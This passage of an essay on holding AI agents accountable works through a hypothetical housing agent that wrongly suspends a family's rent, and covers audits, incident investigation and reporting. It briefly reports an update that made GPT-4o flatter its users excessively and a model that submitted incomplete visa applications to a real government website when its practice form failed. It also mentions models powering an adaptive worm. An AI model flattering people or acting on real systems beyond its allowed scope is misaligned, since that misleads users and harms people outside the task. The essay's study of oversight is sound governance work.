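An ombudsman may want to test the agent as well as read about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor might have. Training data and methods can reveal careless practice, but they do not show how the finished system behaves, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently. Cen and Alur therefore argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can give the system any input and see what it does. They liken this to crash-testing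 a car. An auditor who also had the model's internal parameters could inspect every component.

The ombudsman could test the housing agent without exposing any real family's data by giving a copy of it several hundred invented households, including some with relatives who share a name, and seeing which payments it suspended. The copy would need realistic files and a dummy payment system, so the test would cost more than sending questions to a chatbot. An agent's behaviour also depends on tools and files that a test may not reproduce. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of such tests are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice is therefore too strong for agents, and they themselves list manipulation of audits as a problem for future work.

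They also show that an auditor's starting assumption affects how much evidence a company wants to provide. Suppose the council promises that fewer than 1 per cent of suspensions concern the wrong person.

If the auditor assumes the promise is true until evidence contradicts it, the council benefits from handing over very little evidence. An auditor who received 50 cases and found one error could not reject the promise, because at an error rate of 1 per cent, about 40 per cent of such samples would contain at least one error.

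If the auditor presumes that the promise is false, the council has to prove it true. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need at least 299 randomly chosen cases with no errors. Cen and Alur think the right presumption depends on the context. For an agent that can stop a family's rent, presuming the promise false seems fairer, because the council has the cases and the family does not.

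Auditors need more than black-box access to answer some questions. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify it years before a whistleblower made the problem public. A test of the whole system also doesn't establish whether it treated a particular person wrongly, so an audit cannot replace the mother's right to object.

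### Investigating what went wrong

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate harm after it happens. The method traces a chain of causes, an approach borrowed from aviation and other industries, and sorts the causes into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions and the code around the model | The rule appeared in the instructions, but no code enforced it |
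| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The agent had access to payroll records and the brother's old address |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent took the brother for the father |

An inquiry that stopped at the agent's misunderstanding might recommend a better model. The other two causes suggest simpler fixes, such as blocking the command or requiring a matching date of birth. Causes can be hard to find even with full access. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and the company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

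Ezell and colleagues distinguish what every incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Investigators may need the logs, the system's documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include this material, because companies contribute voluntarily and much of the material is sensitive.

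Existing laws do not guarantee an investigation of this kind. Several places require companies to report AI incidents, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the 2026 break-ins from researchers, government testers and the companies involved. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

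The US government has started to build a process for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance for companies on preparing for incidents.

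Others want a permanent investigator. In September, experts called for a new federal agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). By November there was a bipartisan bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, and lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own agents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

Most of this attention goes to the largest AI developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that widely used agents and freely available models urgently need independent incident reporting too. Developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026, many of them for finance and business. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

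A national board could probably investigate only a few dramatic failures a year, and it would not investigate one family's missing rent. Yet Robodebt consisted of hundreds of thousands of debts, few of which would have justified a national inquiry on their own. People affected by small errors need a forum that handles ordinary complaints and can recognise a pattern in them. An existing housing ombudsman may be better placed to do this than a new AI agency.

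### When having to answer improves judgement

These arrangements partly rely on people taking more care when they know they will have to answer for their decisions. Psychologists have tested this for decades, with mixed results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference, and when it makes them worse.

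Philip Tetlock said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must learn before making a decision that they will have to answer to an audience whom they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to defend earlier statements or actions. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. Under these conditions, people tend to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before anyone else can. In a mock legal case that Tetlock ran in the 1980s, people who expected to justify their conclusions remembered the evidence better and were not unduly swayed by what they read first.

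Other conditions produce worse thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear often say it. People who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it, which psychologists call bolstering. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested predictions about when people would conform, think more carefully or bolster. Lerner and Tetlock add that people who think their audience has no right to question them may assert their views even more strongly or stop trying.

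*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide. Many laboratory studies use artificial tasks, but an experiment listed by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, included professional regulators. Accountability affected how long they took, helped them recall information accurately, and prevented them from giving too much weight to what they had read last.

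None of these studies tested AI agents, but their findings apply to the people who set an agent's permissions, approve its actions and answer for its mistakes. If a council officer has to approve each suspension, the council should tell the officer beforehand that a reviewer will pick some cases at random and ask how the officer checked them. If officers know that the reviewer mainly wants to save money, they will probably approve almost everything. The officer who approved a suspension will be tempted to defend it, so someone else should handle the family's objection.

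Unclear responsibility can undo these benefits. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* warns that people feel less accountable when they can say that the model made the suggestion or that nobody was assigned to check it.

It is also hard to decide whether to judge people by their results or by their process. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging results can be unfair when luck matters a lot, and it encourages people to manipulate the figures. At Heinz, managers who earned bonuses only when profits rose changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. But judging the process can become a ritual in which people concentrate on looking rigorous. The council would probably need to do some of both, checking how officers examined a sample of cases and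 counting how many suspensions turned out to be wrong.

Poorly informed overseers can make matters worse even when they act rationally. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) shows that they may reward bad decisions over good ones because they cannot tell them apart. If councillors saw only how much money the agent had saved, they would praise the head of housing payments for the wrongful suspensions as well as the justified ones.

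### Too many reports

Officials already complain that they spend half their time explaining what they intend to do and the other half explaining why they have not done it. Bovens and colleagues take the complaint seriously, partly because independent scholars share it. They describe four signs of accountability overload:

- the demands take up an extraordinary amount of time and energy
- many of the criteria contradict each other
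- the standards go far beyond good practice, both the organisation's own and that of comparable bodies
- the standards encourage people to pursue the wrong goals or subvert the system

The last sign is the most worrying for AI agents. Organisations that are frequently assessed get better at satisfying assessors, but not necessarily at their work. For example, a council could produce excellent monthly reports on its agent while families were still waiting for someone to answer the phone.

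Most of the duties in the housing case begin only when someone objects or the agent breaks a rule, so they take little time when things go well. The council could also drop routine reports that nobody reads and let several forums use the same preserved records. These measures deal reasonably well with the first two signs of overload but not the last, because officials can manipulate one target as easily as ten. Bovens and colleagues point out that too little accountability has historically been the greater concern.

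### Private data and security

Giving outsiders access to logs can harm the people the logs describe. The mother found the mistake in June because the council had sent her details of the brother's job, which it arguably should have removed. If it had removed them, she would have received 46 pages without the one line that revealed the mistake. Logs may also show fraudsters how the council detects them, or reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

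It is best to give different people different access. In the second version, the family learned from the letter only that the council believed the father had a new job, which was enough for the mother to deny that he had one. The ombudsman could see everything, and the public would get totals. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, strict access controls, and a record of who has looked at what.

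The council can also limit what it stores. In He and colleagues' account, designers can choose which actions leave a trace to a verified agent. Tracing every message gives stronger evidence than tracing each session, but also makes it easier to follow everything an agent does within a service. The council might keep full details of suspensions and much less about routine searches.

None of this removes the danger completely. Someone may steal the stored records, or the police may demand them for a purpose the family never expected. Deleting the records early would reduce that risk but also destroy evidence the family might need, and no technical measure avoids this tradeoff.

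### Speed

An agent can make thousands of decisions before a hearing begins. This is less of a problem for housing payments, because a suspension does not have to take effect within seconds. The council could make the agent wait 14 days before suspending a payment, and let it act at once, with a hearing afterwards, only when an officer can easily reverse the result.

That reply fails when an action is both urgent and irreversible. An agent that defends a network against the kind of worm Matias and Zhang describe cannot wait 14 days, and if it wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers, a later hearing will not undo the harm to patients. Oversight in such cases has to rely mostly on tight permissions and testing. Afterwards a forum can still ask who gave the agent that power and how they tested it, which may protect other hospitals.

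### Small deployers

A large council can handle an ombudsman's questions more easily than a charity with three employees can. But much of the work need not fall on each deployer. Suppliers could build notices, objection forms and an off switch into their products, and small organisations could share a complaints body, as many businesses already do. The duties could also depend on what an agent can do. A charity would need very few of the measures in the table if its agent only drafts newsletters, but nearly all of them if the agent decides who gets emergency housing.

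Some small organisations would still be unable to pay. It seems right that a charity without the staff to answer objections should not let an agent refuse people housing, but this could mean that people wait longer for help. The problem is harder for individuals such as the crabby-rathbun operator, who have no staff. One can realistically ask them only for a working contact address, an off switch and an identity that a court can obtain. These would have given Shambaugh someone to question, though that person might not have been able to pay for the damage.
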